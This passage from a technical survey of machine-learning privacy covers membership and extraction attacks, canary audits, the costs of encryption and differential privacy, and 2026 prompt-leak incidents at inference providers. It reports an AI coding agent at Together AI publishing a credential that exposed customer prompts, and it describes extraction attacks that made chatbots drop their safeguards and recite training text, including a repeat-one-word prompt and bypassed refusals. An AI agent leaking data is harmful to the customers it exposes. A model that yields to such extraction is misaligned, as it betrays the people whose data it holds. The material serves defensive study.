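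DP-SGD provides such a guarantee, and experiments test how well it resists known attacks. Carlini and colleagues had preliminary evidence that even noise too weak for a meaningful bound might stop their attack at low false-positive rates. In the quiz experiments, however, Chen and colleagues found that training with differential privacy reduced the attack's success but did not eliminate it. A differentially private model may still legitimately learn answers that follow from general patterns, so getting some answers right does not show that the guarantee failed.

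*VaultGemma* (2025) describes an extraction test on the differentially private language model of the same name. The test gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about one million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. A continuation counted as a match if all 50 tokens were the same or if it differed by no more than 10 per cent. The model produced no matches of either kind. All of Google's Gemma models trained without differential privacy showed some memorisation, including Gemma 2, whose data and older training recipe VaultGemma shared.

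A result of zero does not rule out memorisation. If the samples had been chosen purely at random, zero matches in a million would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model repeats fewer than about three sequences in a million. Up to about 39,000 of its roughly 13 billion training sequences could therefore be recoverable. The developers instead spread the samples evenly across their sources, which makes the estimate rougher. They also prompted the model only with the original opening words, and other prompts might have given a different result.

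Hayes and colleagues show that an extraction test can miss texts that a model can reproduce if it generates only one continuation for each. They took the 1,000 texts that the membership attack had ranked as most likely to be members for one of their models, 713 of which were. The easiest to extract had about a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a single attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of seeing it. An ordinary extraction test would record this text as safe. An attacker who has the weights could make that many attempts, but would still have to recognise the right text among the wrong ones.

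### Audits with canaries

Developers can measure leakage more directly by planting *canaries*, unique strings or records that they invent for the purpose. The hospitals might insert the sentence "The access code for ward 7 is 483920" into one training note. Nobody could guess the code, so a model that prefers it to other codes must have learned it from that note. A common measure, called *exposure*, compares the canary with every other possible code:

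exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the canary)

The canary's rank is 1 if the model assigns it the highest probability of the million six-digit codes. Its exposure is then about 19.9 bits, the maximum, and the code is easy to extract. If the canary ranks in the middle, at 500,000, its exposure is 1 bit, which is typical of a model that has learned nothing about it.

Canaries can also show that a claim of differential privacy is false. The hospitals invent 2,000 records and flip a coin for each, which puts about 1,000 into the training data and leaves about 1,000 out. After training, they run a membership attack on all of them. Rearranging the DP limit on membership inference gives

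ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the attack flags 300 of the 1,000 planted records and 10 of the 1,000 others. With a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4. If the hospitals had promised ε = 2, they would need to look for a mistake in their program or their calculation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because ε would have to be at least 2.7 even if the true false-positive rate were twice the measured one.

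The number of canaries limits what an audit can prove. If the attack found all 1,000 planted records and flagged none of the others, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. The audit would then establish only that ε is at least about 5.8, even if the model offered no privacy. Planting canaries also requires changing the training run, which Carlini and colleagues give as the reason most auditors instead run a membership attack on the finished model.

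A low score in either kind of audit does not prove that a model is safe, because a better attack may exist. On the ten-class photographs, the original shadow-model attack found 0.3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while the likelihood-ratio attack found 28 times as many. Che and colleagues found that audits based on a model's loss can pass a model that still leaks its training text. Hospitals that audit one training run and delete the records of the patients it exposes may also find other patients exposed in the next run.

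The meaning of a high score also depends on what the attacker already knows, because membership attacks start from that information. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on health records by giving it part of a patient's history and measuring how well it predicted the rest. The study argues that a successful attack puts a patient at serious risk if the information in the prompt could identify that patient, for instance through a unique diagnosis. According to the study, an attack that worked with much less information about the person would be far more concerning. An employer with Maria's full blood counts from a staff health check could run the attacks in this section, but one who knew only her age and postcode would first have to fill in the rest of her record.

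## Measurements of what each promise costs

The hospitals can block many of these attacks by computing on encrypted records and adding noise during training. Encrypted computation gives nearly the same answers as ordinary computation but takes far more time, memory and network traffic. Training with differential privacy (DP), which adds the noise, makes the model less accurate, and reducing that loss takes more data and computing power.

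### Encrypted queries

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared homomorphic encryption (HE) with two forms of secure multi-party computation (MPC) on the same hardware. The largest language model it tested was BERT-Base, which has 110 million weights and analyses text but does not generate it. In one form of MPC, two servers exchange many messages while they process a query. In the other, they exchange fewer messages but use up large one-time keys received beforehand. The table gives the seconds needed for one text of 128 tokens, including preparation.

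| Network between the servers | MPC with many messages | MPC with one-time keys | HE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same site, 50 GB per second | 5.3 | 5.9 | 149 |
| Same site, 1 GB per second | 9.1 | 24 | 149 |
| Long distance, 50 GB per second | 183 | 38 | 149 |
| Long distance, 1 GB per second | 187 | 55 | 149 |
| Long distance, 70 MB per second | 243 | 301 | 149 |

The HE time is an estimate because one layer of the model would have needed about 112 gigabytes, more than the graphics processor (GPU) could hold. The network delays are also estimates, calculated from the number and size of the messages rather than measured over real long-distance links.

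Distance matters more than bandwidth for the first form of MPC. At 50 gigabytes per second, moving the servers from one site to distant sites raises its running time from 5.3 to 183 seconds. Only the round-trip delay changes, from 0.02 to 70 milliseconds, which implies that the servers wait for about 2,500 round trips, and more bandwidth would not shorten that wait. The hospitals could put both servers in one building, but a single company might then control both and combine their shares. Huang, Maeng and Suh therefore treat the long-distance figures as the realistic ones.

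One-time keys reduce the waiting but can run out. On the slowest link, the servers could handle about six queries per second with a small image model while their keys lasted, but only 0.4 once they had to wait for new ones. Processing many texts together also helps, because the texts share the round trips. With 128 texts at once, the first form of MPC handled 51 times as many per second over the fastest long-distance link. Batching would suit a hospital processing its archive overnight, but it wouldn't help a doctor waiting for one answer.

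HE and MPC also differ in dollar cost. Huang, Maeng and Suh price a rented GPU at about a tenth of a cent per second, so the HE query costs about 15 cents. For MPC, most of the cost is data transfer. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an older MPC system that took about an hour and exchanged 371 gigabytes to classify one photograph. At two cents per gigabyte, the transfer alone would cost more than seven dollars.

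Huang, Maeng and Suh cite an accuracy loss of only 0.2 to 0.4 per cent for BERT-Base under HE, which has to approximate some functions, and a negligible loss under MPC.

### Encrypted language models

A language model first reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. The fastest HE results cover only the reading. Themis (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an HE system with public code, took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU to process a 128-token prompt with a Meta model of eight billion weights, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and prompt length, also on one H100.

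Writing the answer takes much longer. *Cachemir* (2026) estimates 1.61 minutes per new token with the same Llama model, based on adding up measurements of the model's parts. Kanpak and Unat (2026) point out in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that in existing systems the user's computer has to take part in generating every token. Their own system lets the server choose each token while it is still encrypted, so the doctor can disconnect until the answer is ready. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019.

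| System | Model | Hardware | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One H100 | Read 128 tokens | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One RTX PRO 6000 | Read 128 tokens | 85.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000 | Read 128 tokens | 21.6 s |
| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | One A100 | Write one token | About 97 s |
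| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | One H100 | Write one token, user offline | 544 s |

Kanpak and Unat's system also needs 4,630 seconds to process the prompt. If every token took 544 seconds, a 100-token answer would take about 16 hours, including the prompt. The hospitals' service could therefore return a single encrypted probability of tuberculosis in well under a minute on eight GPUs, but a written assessment would take too long to be useful. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol. Protecting against a server that tampers with the computation would add overhead.

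Figures for MPC with language models are harder to compare. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) lists 200 and 832 seconds for two 2023 systems running a seven-billion-weight model, but doesn't give the prompt length or network alongside the times. Newer designs such as *FuseFSS* (2026) give each of two servers its own GPU and do part of the work before the query arrives, so their query times exclude that preparation. For BERT-Base over a long-distance link of one gigabyte per second, preparation took 21 of the 55 seconds.

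### Trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are much faster because they compute on readable data inside the chip. *SpliTEE* (2026) tested language models with three to four billion weights inside Intel's TDX, a TEE on an ordinary processor. TDX was on average 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU, but the same processor without protection was already 13 times slower, so the protection itself added only about 8 per cent to the running time. Generating 800 tokens in TDX took almost 83 seconds, or about a tenth of a second per token. That is roughly a thousandth of the time per token that HE took with the larger Llama model.

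*SpliTEE* also proposes adding noise to the data inside the TEE and running part of the work on an unprotected GPU, which cut the 83 seconds to at most 36. One version allows ε = 1 for each token. By basic composition, a 100-token description of a patient would have a total ε of 100, which guarantees almost nothing about the privacy of the text as a whole. Another version uses ε = 1/√n per token for a prompt of n tokens, which lowers the total for 100 tokens to 10.

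Recent Nvidia GPUs have their own confidential mode, which avoids this compromise. *EnclaveX* (2026) ran an eight-billion-weight Llama model on such a GPU connected to a protected virtual machine. Its software for verifying the whole system did not slow the model compared with a machine already running in confidential mode, so the result covers only the verification software and not the effect of confidential mode itself.

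### What noise does to a language model

A model trained with DP answers as quickly as any other model of its size, but its answers are worse. The clearest measurement of this loss in a language model trained with DP from the beginning comes from VaultGemma, which has one billion weights and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 per sequence. Its developers compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages.

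| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Each HellaSwag question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent. VaultGemma scores 14 points above guessing, and Gemma 3 scores 36 points above. VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

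DP may not explain the whole gap, because Gemma 3 belongs to a newer generation, while VaultGemma used the data and older recipe of Gemma 2. The developers also limited VaultGemma to short sequences, which reduced the computing needed and let them use larger batches. Larger batches help in private training because the noise added at each step does not grow with the number of sequences. VaultGemma was trained on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips with batches of about 518,000 sequences, and processed about 53 trillion tokens, equivalent to four passes over its training data.

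VaultGemma still seems to be the largest language model trained from scratch with DP. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, names only VaultGemma as an example of training from scratch. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also uses it as its example of a privately pre-trained model. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has used DP to fine-tune larger models, with several billion weights. The guarantee for those models covers only the fine-tuning data.

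### Noise and false statements

Test scores do not show what a model generates when it has failed to learn something. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often such models generate false statements, known as hallucinations. They had models write encyclopedia articles, used another model to split each article into single claims, and checked the claims against the Wikipedia article on the same topic. The score is the percentage of claims that passed.

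| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Gemma 2 2B scored higher than VaultGemma. Both trained on the same mixture of data, so the data cannot explain the difference, but Gemma 2 2B has twice as many weights, which might. VaultGemma scored almost the same as GPT-2 on the science test, even though VaultGemma probably trained on the Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 could not have, because the articles date from after 2020.

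Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 newer Wikipedia articles. Before fine-tuning, 32.9 per cent of its claims about AI topics were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 per cent. Fine-tuning with DP lost most of that gain at ε = 16, where 33.8 per cent were correct, and all of it at ε = 8, where 31.6 per cent were. The differences were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles.

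The automatic check sometimes agreed poorly with human readers, but five computer science students who judged a sample of the AI articles found the same pattern. Among the better articles, the source text supported 54 per cent of the claims from the ordinary model and 32 per cent of those from the model with ε = 16.

DP is supposed to stop a model from learning facts that appear in only one record, but the models made false claims in place of those facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads a model's predictions over more possible next words, which makes wrong words more likely. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem. On the science articles, the model with ε = 16 often had the better perplexity but made more false claims.

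This suggests that a model privately fine-tuned on the hospitals' notes might keep the public model's medical knowledge but write unreliable assessments of conditions it learned about only from those notes. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss of the knowledge a model had before fine-tuning. They did not test ways of teaching a model to express uncertainty, which might reduce the false claims.

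### Adding noise that nobody knows in full

Hospitals that want both promises can combine encryption with DP, but they must decide who adds the noise. A cloud operator that added it would see the exact total, and if each hospital added enough to protect its own update, the total would be noisier than necessary. Capano and colleagues describe *partial noise*, in which each party adds a share that is too small to protect its update alone but enough when combined with the others.

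Suppose the hospitals' updates are again 12, 30 and 5, and the guarantee requires noise with a variance of 36 on the total. The hospitals again compute modulo 100 and use the same masks.

1. Each hospital clips its patients' gradients and computes its update.
2. Each draws its own random number with a variance of 12. The numbers are independent, so their variances add up to 36. Suppose they are 3, −4 and 2.
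3. Each adds its number to its update, which gives 15, 26 and 7.
4. Each applies its masks and sends the result. The server receives 43, 45 and 60.
5. The server adds these to get 148, or 48 modulo 100. The masks have cancelled, and the noise has not.

Nobody sees the true total of 47. The masks are essential because a noisy update such as 15 would have too little protection if the server could read it.

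Each hospital still knows its own random number. If hospitals B and C work together, they can subtract theirs from the published total and leave only hospital A's noise, with a variance of 12 instead of 36. To prevent this, every party must add more. If the total needs variance σ² and up to t of n parties may conspire, each party's noise must have a variance of at least

σ² / (n − t)

With n = 3 and t = 2, each hospital has to add noise with the full variance of 36. The total noise then has a variance of 108, and the typical error rises from 6 to about 10.4.

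Capano and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training a network with about 90,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They used federated learning, with 100 participants sending updates in each round. Random guessing would be about 10 per cent accurate.

| Training at ε = 1, unless stated otherwise | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no protection | 96.6% |
| Trusted party adds central noise | 95.8% |
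| Training on encrypted data, central noise | 95.6% |
| Federated learning without DP | 92.3% |
| Federated learning, central noise | 87.1% |
| Federated learning, partial noise, half may conspire | 80.0% |
| Federated learning, local noise | 39.6% |
| Federated learning, partial noise, all but one may conspire | 15.2% |

Partial noise works well if the hospitals can assume that few of the others will collude, but fails if each trusts none of the others. In training on encrypted data, the two servers can add the partial noise instead of the 100 participants. Accuracy then stayed at 95.4 per cent even when one server might subtract its share of the noise.

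The parties can also draw the noise together inside an MPC protocol, so that none of them knows any part of it and no extra noise is needed, but this is slow. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports that drawing one number over a long-distance link took about 19 seconds for a Laplace distribution and 61 seconds for a normal distribution.

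Fu and Wang also found that a common way of generating the noise breaks the privacy guarantee. Many protocols draw a small random number and multiply it by a public scale. Suppose the scale is 3 and the exact total, in the smallest units the computer uses, is 101 with Maria's record and 100 without it. The noise is always a multiple of 3, so a total of 100 can become 97, 100 or 103, while 101 can become 98, 101 or 104. Anyone who sees 103 knows that Maria's record was absent. An attack using this pattern succeeded almost every time against two published systems once the scale reached 2. Fu and Wang's replacement draws whole numbers of the right size directly, and it was 190 to 1,317 times faster than the flawed method.

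### Training under encryption

According to Capano and colleagues, training entirely on encrypted data can be about 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Federated learning is about ten times faster than encrypted training, but it reveals the intermediate models. The paper's measurements show a wider gap in some settings. The table gives the time in seconds for one training step on a fast local network, with 500 records for encrypted training and 60 records per participant for federated learning.

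| Set-up | Federated learning | Training on encrypted data |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.19 | 6.49 |
| No DP, one record at a time | 0.22 | 627.73 |
| DP with partial noise | 0.25 | 1,236.81 |
| DP with noise drawn by MPC | 3.11 | 1,238.87 |

Without DP, the encrypted step took about 34 times as long as the federated one. With DP and partial noise, it took almost 5,000 times as long, because clipping needs a separate gradient for each record. In federated learning, participants clip on readable data, where efficient shortcuts exist. Under MPC, the servers must process the records one by one, and the comparisons and square roots in clipping are slow. At these speeds, one encrypted pass over 60,000 digits would take about 13 minutes without DP and 41 hours with it. Drawing the noise by MPC adds little to the encrypted time but makes a federated step 12 times slower.

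The practical remedy is to encrypt less of the computation. In one system that Capano and colleagues cite, the data holders extract features from their images on their own computers, and the servers train only a simple model on those features. This was 100 times faster than training a more complex network on the images, and just as accurate.

Jin, Rachuri and colleagues (2026), in *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning*, apply the same idea to organisations that hold different facts about the same people, such as a bank and a credit card company. Each organisation runs its own part of the model on readable data. Three servers use MPC to update the shared part and add noise before releasing anything. Because of the post-processing property, the organisations can use the released values to adjust their own parts without weakening the guarantee. This made it feasible to train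 the image network ResNet-18, which was infeasible when all of the training ran under MPC. The design assumes that all parties follow the protocol and that at most one of the three servers tries to spy.

### From small benchmarks to large models

VaultGemma is about 11,000 times larger than a network with 90,000 weights, but the hospitals could not estimate its time and communication needs by multiplying the smaller network's by 11,000, because the best method may change with size. Over a long-distance link of one gigabyte per second, Huang, Maeng and Suh found that BERT-Tiny, a model with 4.4 million weights, took 4.0 seconds with HE and 6.2 with MPC. The larger BERT-Base took 149 seconds with HE and 55 with MPC using one-time keys. Running time can also jump once a layer no longer fits on the GPU, since moving encrypted data back and forth could make BERT-Base 30 times slower.

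Accuracy on small tasks is also a poor guide to how much accuracy a large model will lose. Central noise at ε = 1 lowered the digit network's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, while VaultGemma, with a weaker guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence, scored 22 points below Gemma 3 on HellaSwag. Thousands of images show each digit, so the common pattern survives the noise, but many of the facts a language model needs appear only a few times and are more easily lost.

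Small experiments can also make DP look worse than it is. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and found that, at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. Yet VaultGemma at ε = 2 answered more trivia questions correctly than the largest GPT-2. VaultGemma's huge batches reduced the effect of the noise, and a single batch contained about 50 times as many sequences as the three hospitals have patients. The hospitals could therefore expect a larger loss than VaultGemma's if they trained a language model from scratch at the same ε.

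## What services in use have shown

Few commercial AI services use even the least demanding of these protections. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, the companies that run the models, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that at most 0.5 per cent of these go to providers specialising in trusted hardware. Other providers can generally read every prompt, so their customers rely on promises about what happens to it.

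### Bait in two million prompts

The security company Dragos tested those promises between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that its researchers sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing canaries, which were web links and working keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts. Each canary appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have obtained it from that prompt. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos could trace each attempt to use a canary to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

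Many of the prompts requested *zero data retention* (ZDR), under which a provider does not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. The fullest press account, The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), reports break-ins at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest dated from mid-July. In the largest, the intruder took every request Dragos sent to the provider during a few short periods in late October. In the other two, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. The providers handled real customers' prompts alongside the bait, and Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied those too.

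Some of the requests stolen in October were ones the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the intruder was copying traffic as it arrived. If so, the theft came before a provider applies its retention settings, as KBY Technologies points out. Nobody has confirmed this as the cause.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, individuals offered models at very low prices, turned on logging and read the incoming requests. One of them, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in. One of the AWS keys this person tried had come through a different gateway, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

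Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory, which it does not name, had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". The same thing happened when the prompts went through American companies that resell the laboratory's models.

An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software may open links automatically. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax gave this explanation on 24 November, saying its monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, including zero-data-retention (ZDR) ones, stored them in security logs and visited some of them. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. Since Dragos has not named the laboratory, it is unclear whether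 the two accounts concern the same requests.

One incident is harder to attribute to a scanner. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu, and within two minutes people opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters. Dragos concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log containing only links would explain the post equally well.

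On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). The company says in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it withdrew some endpoints only as a precaution, and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It plans to run similar tests continually. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Dragos*, a German news report, that neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three that suffered break-ins.

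### What the providers admitted

Several providers published their own accounts. The table draws on Cornelißen for the first three and on NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) for the last.

| Provider | What went wrong | What outsiders could read | Would storing nothing have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a credential to a private store of prompt samples | Samples mainly from four days in June and July | Yes |
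| Phala | An intruder took over a server running without its full protections | Requests to one model, 21 October to 8 November | No, the intruder could read requests during processing |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests on to MiniMax's own service | Some requests for MiniMax models, dates not given | Only if MiniMax stored nothing either |
| NEAR AI | An intruder exploited a flaw in the software that runs the models | Requests on one server on 8 November, including confidential ones | No, for the same reason as at Phala |

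Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI had collected its samples for routine testing, with authorisation, and that they included five of Dragos's decoy credentials. Together AI has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts, which addresses its own failure but would not have helped Phala's customers.

A company can expose the data of people who may never have heard of it. In November the provider Fireworks AI disclosed an incident that exposed some users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking app (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

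### What the bait could not catch

A canary raises an alarm only if the thief uses it. Suppose an intruder copies a share c of all requests and tries a share u of the keys found in them. If the researchers send k baited prompts, the chance that no alarm goes off is

(1 − cu)^k

With c = 1 per cent, u = 10 per cent and 200 prompts, the researchers would miss the intruder 82 per cent of the time. They would need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that to 5 per cent. The October intruder was easier to catch because they copied everything for a while and tested some keys within hours.

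The AWS keys used as bait also attract a particular kind of thief, one who wants computing power or access to company systems. Someone who wants to know which patients have HIV could learn the diagnosis by reading an outside doctor's query and would have no reason to try a key. Three break-ins is therefore a minimum, and it cannot be turned into a rate, because a provider where no alarm went off may be secure or may have been broken into by someone who never tried a key.

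### A promise not to keep the data

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a policy on what a provider does with a prompt it has already read. Among the points of access that Staab and colleagues identify along the data's route, ZDR removes the stored copy but leaves the incoming query readable. A customer cannot see whether the provider complies, and learns of a breach only if someone discloses it or sets up a test that catches it.

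The policy also binds only the company that receives the request, but a prompt sent through a gateway may pass through several companies, each of which sees all of it. On intruders, Moore said that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

OpenRouter has several privacy settings that sound similar but do different things. A customer who switches off training avoids providers that train on prompts, but the prompts may still go to a provider that stores them. A separate setting excludes providers that may store data, and another restricts requests to endpoints with zero data retention (ZDR) status. Dragos advises customers to choose the providers themselves and to test whether the settings change where requests go. It considers a direct contract with the company that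 runs the model the least exposed way to use an outside service, though that company can still be breached.

A technical guarantee limits what the provider can read. If a doctor encrypts a query so that only a protected machine can decrypt it, an employee or an intruder in the storage system sees scrambled data. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the chip and the software, but outsiders can examine some of these assumptions.

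### Services that run on trusted hardware

Apple introduced the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own models:

1. The phone obtains certificates from Apple's servers that identify the software each one is running.
2. It checks that this software appears in a public log, where Apple must list every version it uses.
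3. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can open it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
4. The server answers and deletes the request. Apple built the servers without remote login or general-purpose logging, so its staff have no ordinary way to look inside.

Apple publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. The main difference from ZDR is that the phone sends nothing to a server whose software is not in the log.

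OpenAI announced on 25 November 2026 that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. The service processes prompts and answers on isolated hardware whose security customers can check (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) that the product is in alpha and has no published price. OpenAI pairs it with zero data retention (ZDR) and an automated safety review that staff can complete without seeing the content. Anthropic took another approach in September. It stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends automatic misuse warnings to the customer instead of having employees read the conversations.

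Attestation lets a customer compare the code on a protected machine with a published version before sending anything. Miller describes how outside auditors can also keep the certificates and later examine what ran on a given day. This gives customers evidence about the provider's software that no written policy offers, but the evidence is useful only if someone examines it.

### When the hardware was not enough

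Phala runs only services of this type. Its breach began in a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. The intruder could read requests because the server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller concludes that the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Someone had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

NEAR AI had confidential computing switched on, but the software running inside it was faulty. An intruder ran code within one protected server and could have observed the requests that server was processing. NEAR AI says that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the program that handles the data. The company fixed the flaw and replaced its credentials.

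Outside reviewers had come close to preventing this. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had been reviewing the published software since July. In August it noted that some administrative functions required no password, but it missed the two other weaknesses that the intruder combined with this one. Miller also describes a flaw at Venice, a reseller of such services, that would let an insider read answers Venice advertised as end-to-end encrypted. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, in 2025.

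The chips also have weaknesses. Khandelwal (2026), in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, reports an attack by researchers at three universities and Google. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to the machine to insert a circuit board that costs less than 200 dollars to build. The board makes the processor accept outdated memory contents as current.

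On Intel's hardware, the researchers could read a customer's protected data and alter the record that attestation relies on, so that a machine under their control would pass as a trusted one. Some of the results held only under Intel's default setting. Researchers had published two related attacks in October 2025, but one could only observe data and the other worked only on an older type of memory.

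Most criminals cannot meet these conditions, but the cloud operator can, because it owns the machine and employs the people in the building. The hardware is supposed to protect the hospitals from this operator. Even so, the two known break-ins at providers using trusted hardware came through ordinary software errors, which suggests that the hospitals should examine the program first.

### From a conversation to a training set

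None of these services limits what a model would reveal if anyone later trained it on the customers' prompts.

The security company Truffle Security found an example of how a prompt can end up in training data. Someone pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's AWS key into a chatbot. A public collection of chatbot conversations included the exchange, about 18 copies of it spread, and the key still worked when the researchers found it. In all, they counted 11,496 working keys to AI providers' services in 1,210 datasets. They showed that the secrets were available for training, but did not show that any model repeats them.

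*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that a commercial chatbot can repeat its training text. ChatGPT almost never did so in ordinary use, because OpenAI had trained it to behave as an assistant. The researchers found that asking it to repeat one word forever sometimes made it drop that behaviour and produce unrelated text, some of it memorised. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched a large collection of public web text.

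Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages from a chatbot for about 200 dollars. Of the outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9 per cent contained memorised ones, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The chatbot later stopped complying with the prompt they had used, but they argued that blocking one prompt leaves the memorised text in the weights, where another prompt may reach it.

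Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four later commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Without trying to bypass any safeguards, they extracted 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent of one book after the researchers bypassed its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 needed many more attempts and refused to continue after about 4 per cent.

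All four models have since been replaced, and a famous novel is easy to extract because its text probably appears in the training data many times. A patient's note that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced, as the experiments on repeated training data showed. But the lack of such reports does not show that the hospitals' notes are safe, because researchers can confirm an extraction only by comparing it with text they already have. If a chatbot printed a sentence from a private medical letter, the reader usually could not tell it from an invented one. Published counts therefore come mostly from text that was already public.

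### Keyboards and photographs

Some products limit what their models reveal, and their makers have published the terms of the privacy guarantees. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as a person types. The phones train the model by federated learning, and Google adds noise so that the result satisfies differential privacy (DP). The privacy unit is everything one device contributes.

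Google announced the first such model, for Spanish, in 2022, with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports more than twenty further models. It gives their guarantees as a different number, ρ, which measures the privacy loss accumulated over all the rounds of training. A simple formula converts ρ into an ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

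The published models have ρ between 0.2 and 2, which corresponds to an ε between about 4.5 and 15.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The Spanish model's ρ was 0.81, which the conversion formula turns into an ε of 9.4. Google reported 8.9 because it used a tighter calculation.

Under the bound by Che and colleagues, an attacker with one guess at a random six-digit number succeeds at most about 0.7 per cent of the time when ε = 8.9. At ε = 15.6, the bound no longer restricts that attacker. Neither value meaningfully limits an attacker guessing a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a phone's owner has HIV.

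These values look much weaker than VaultGemma's ε of 2, but the guarantees cover different units. VaultGemma's covers one sequence of text, so it is weaker for anyone whose writing fills several. Gboard's covers all the typing that one device contributes. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two devices, so their guarantee is weaker than either figure suggests.

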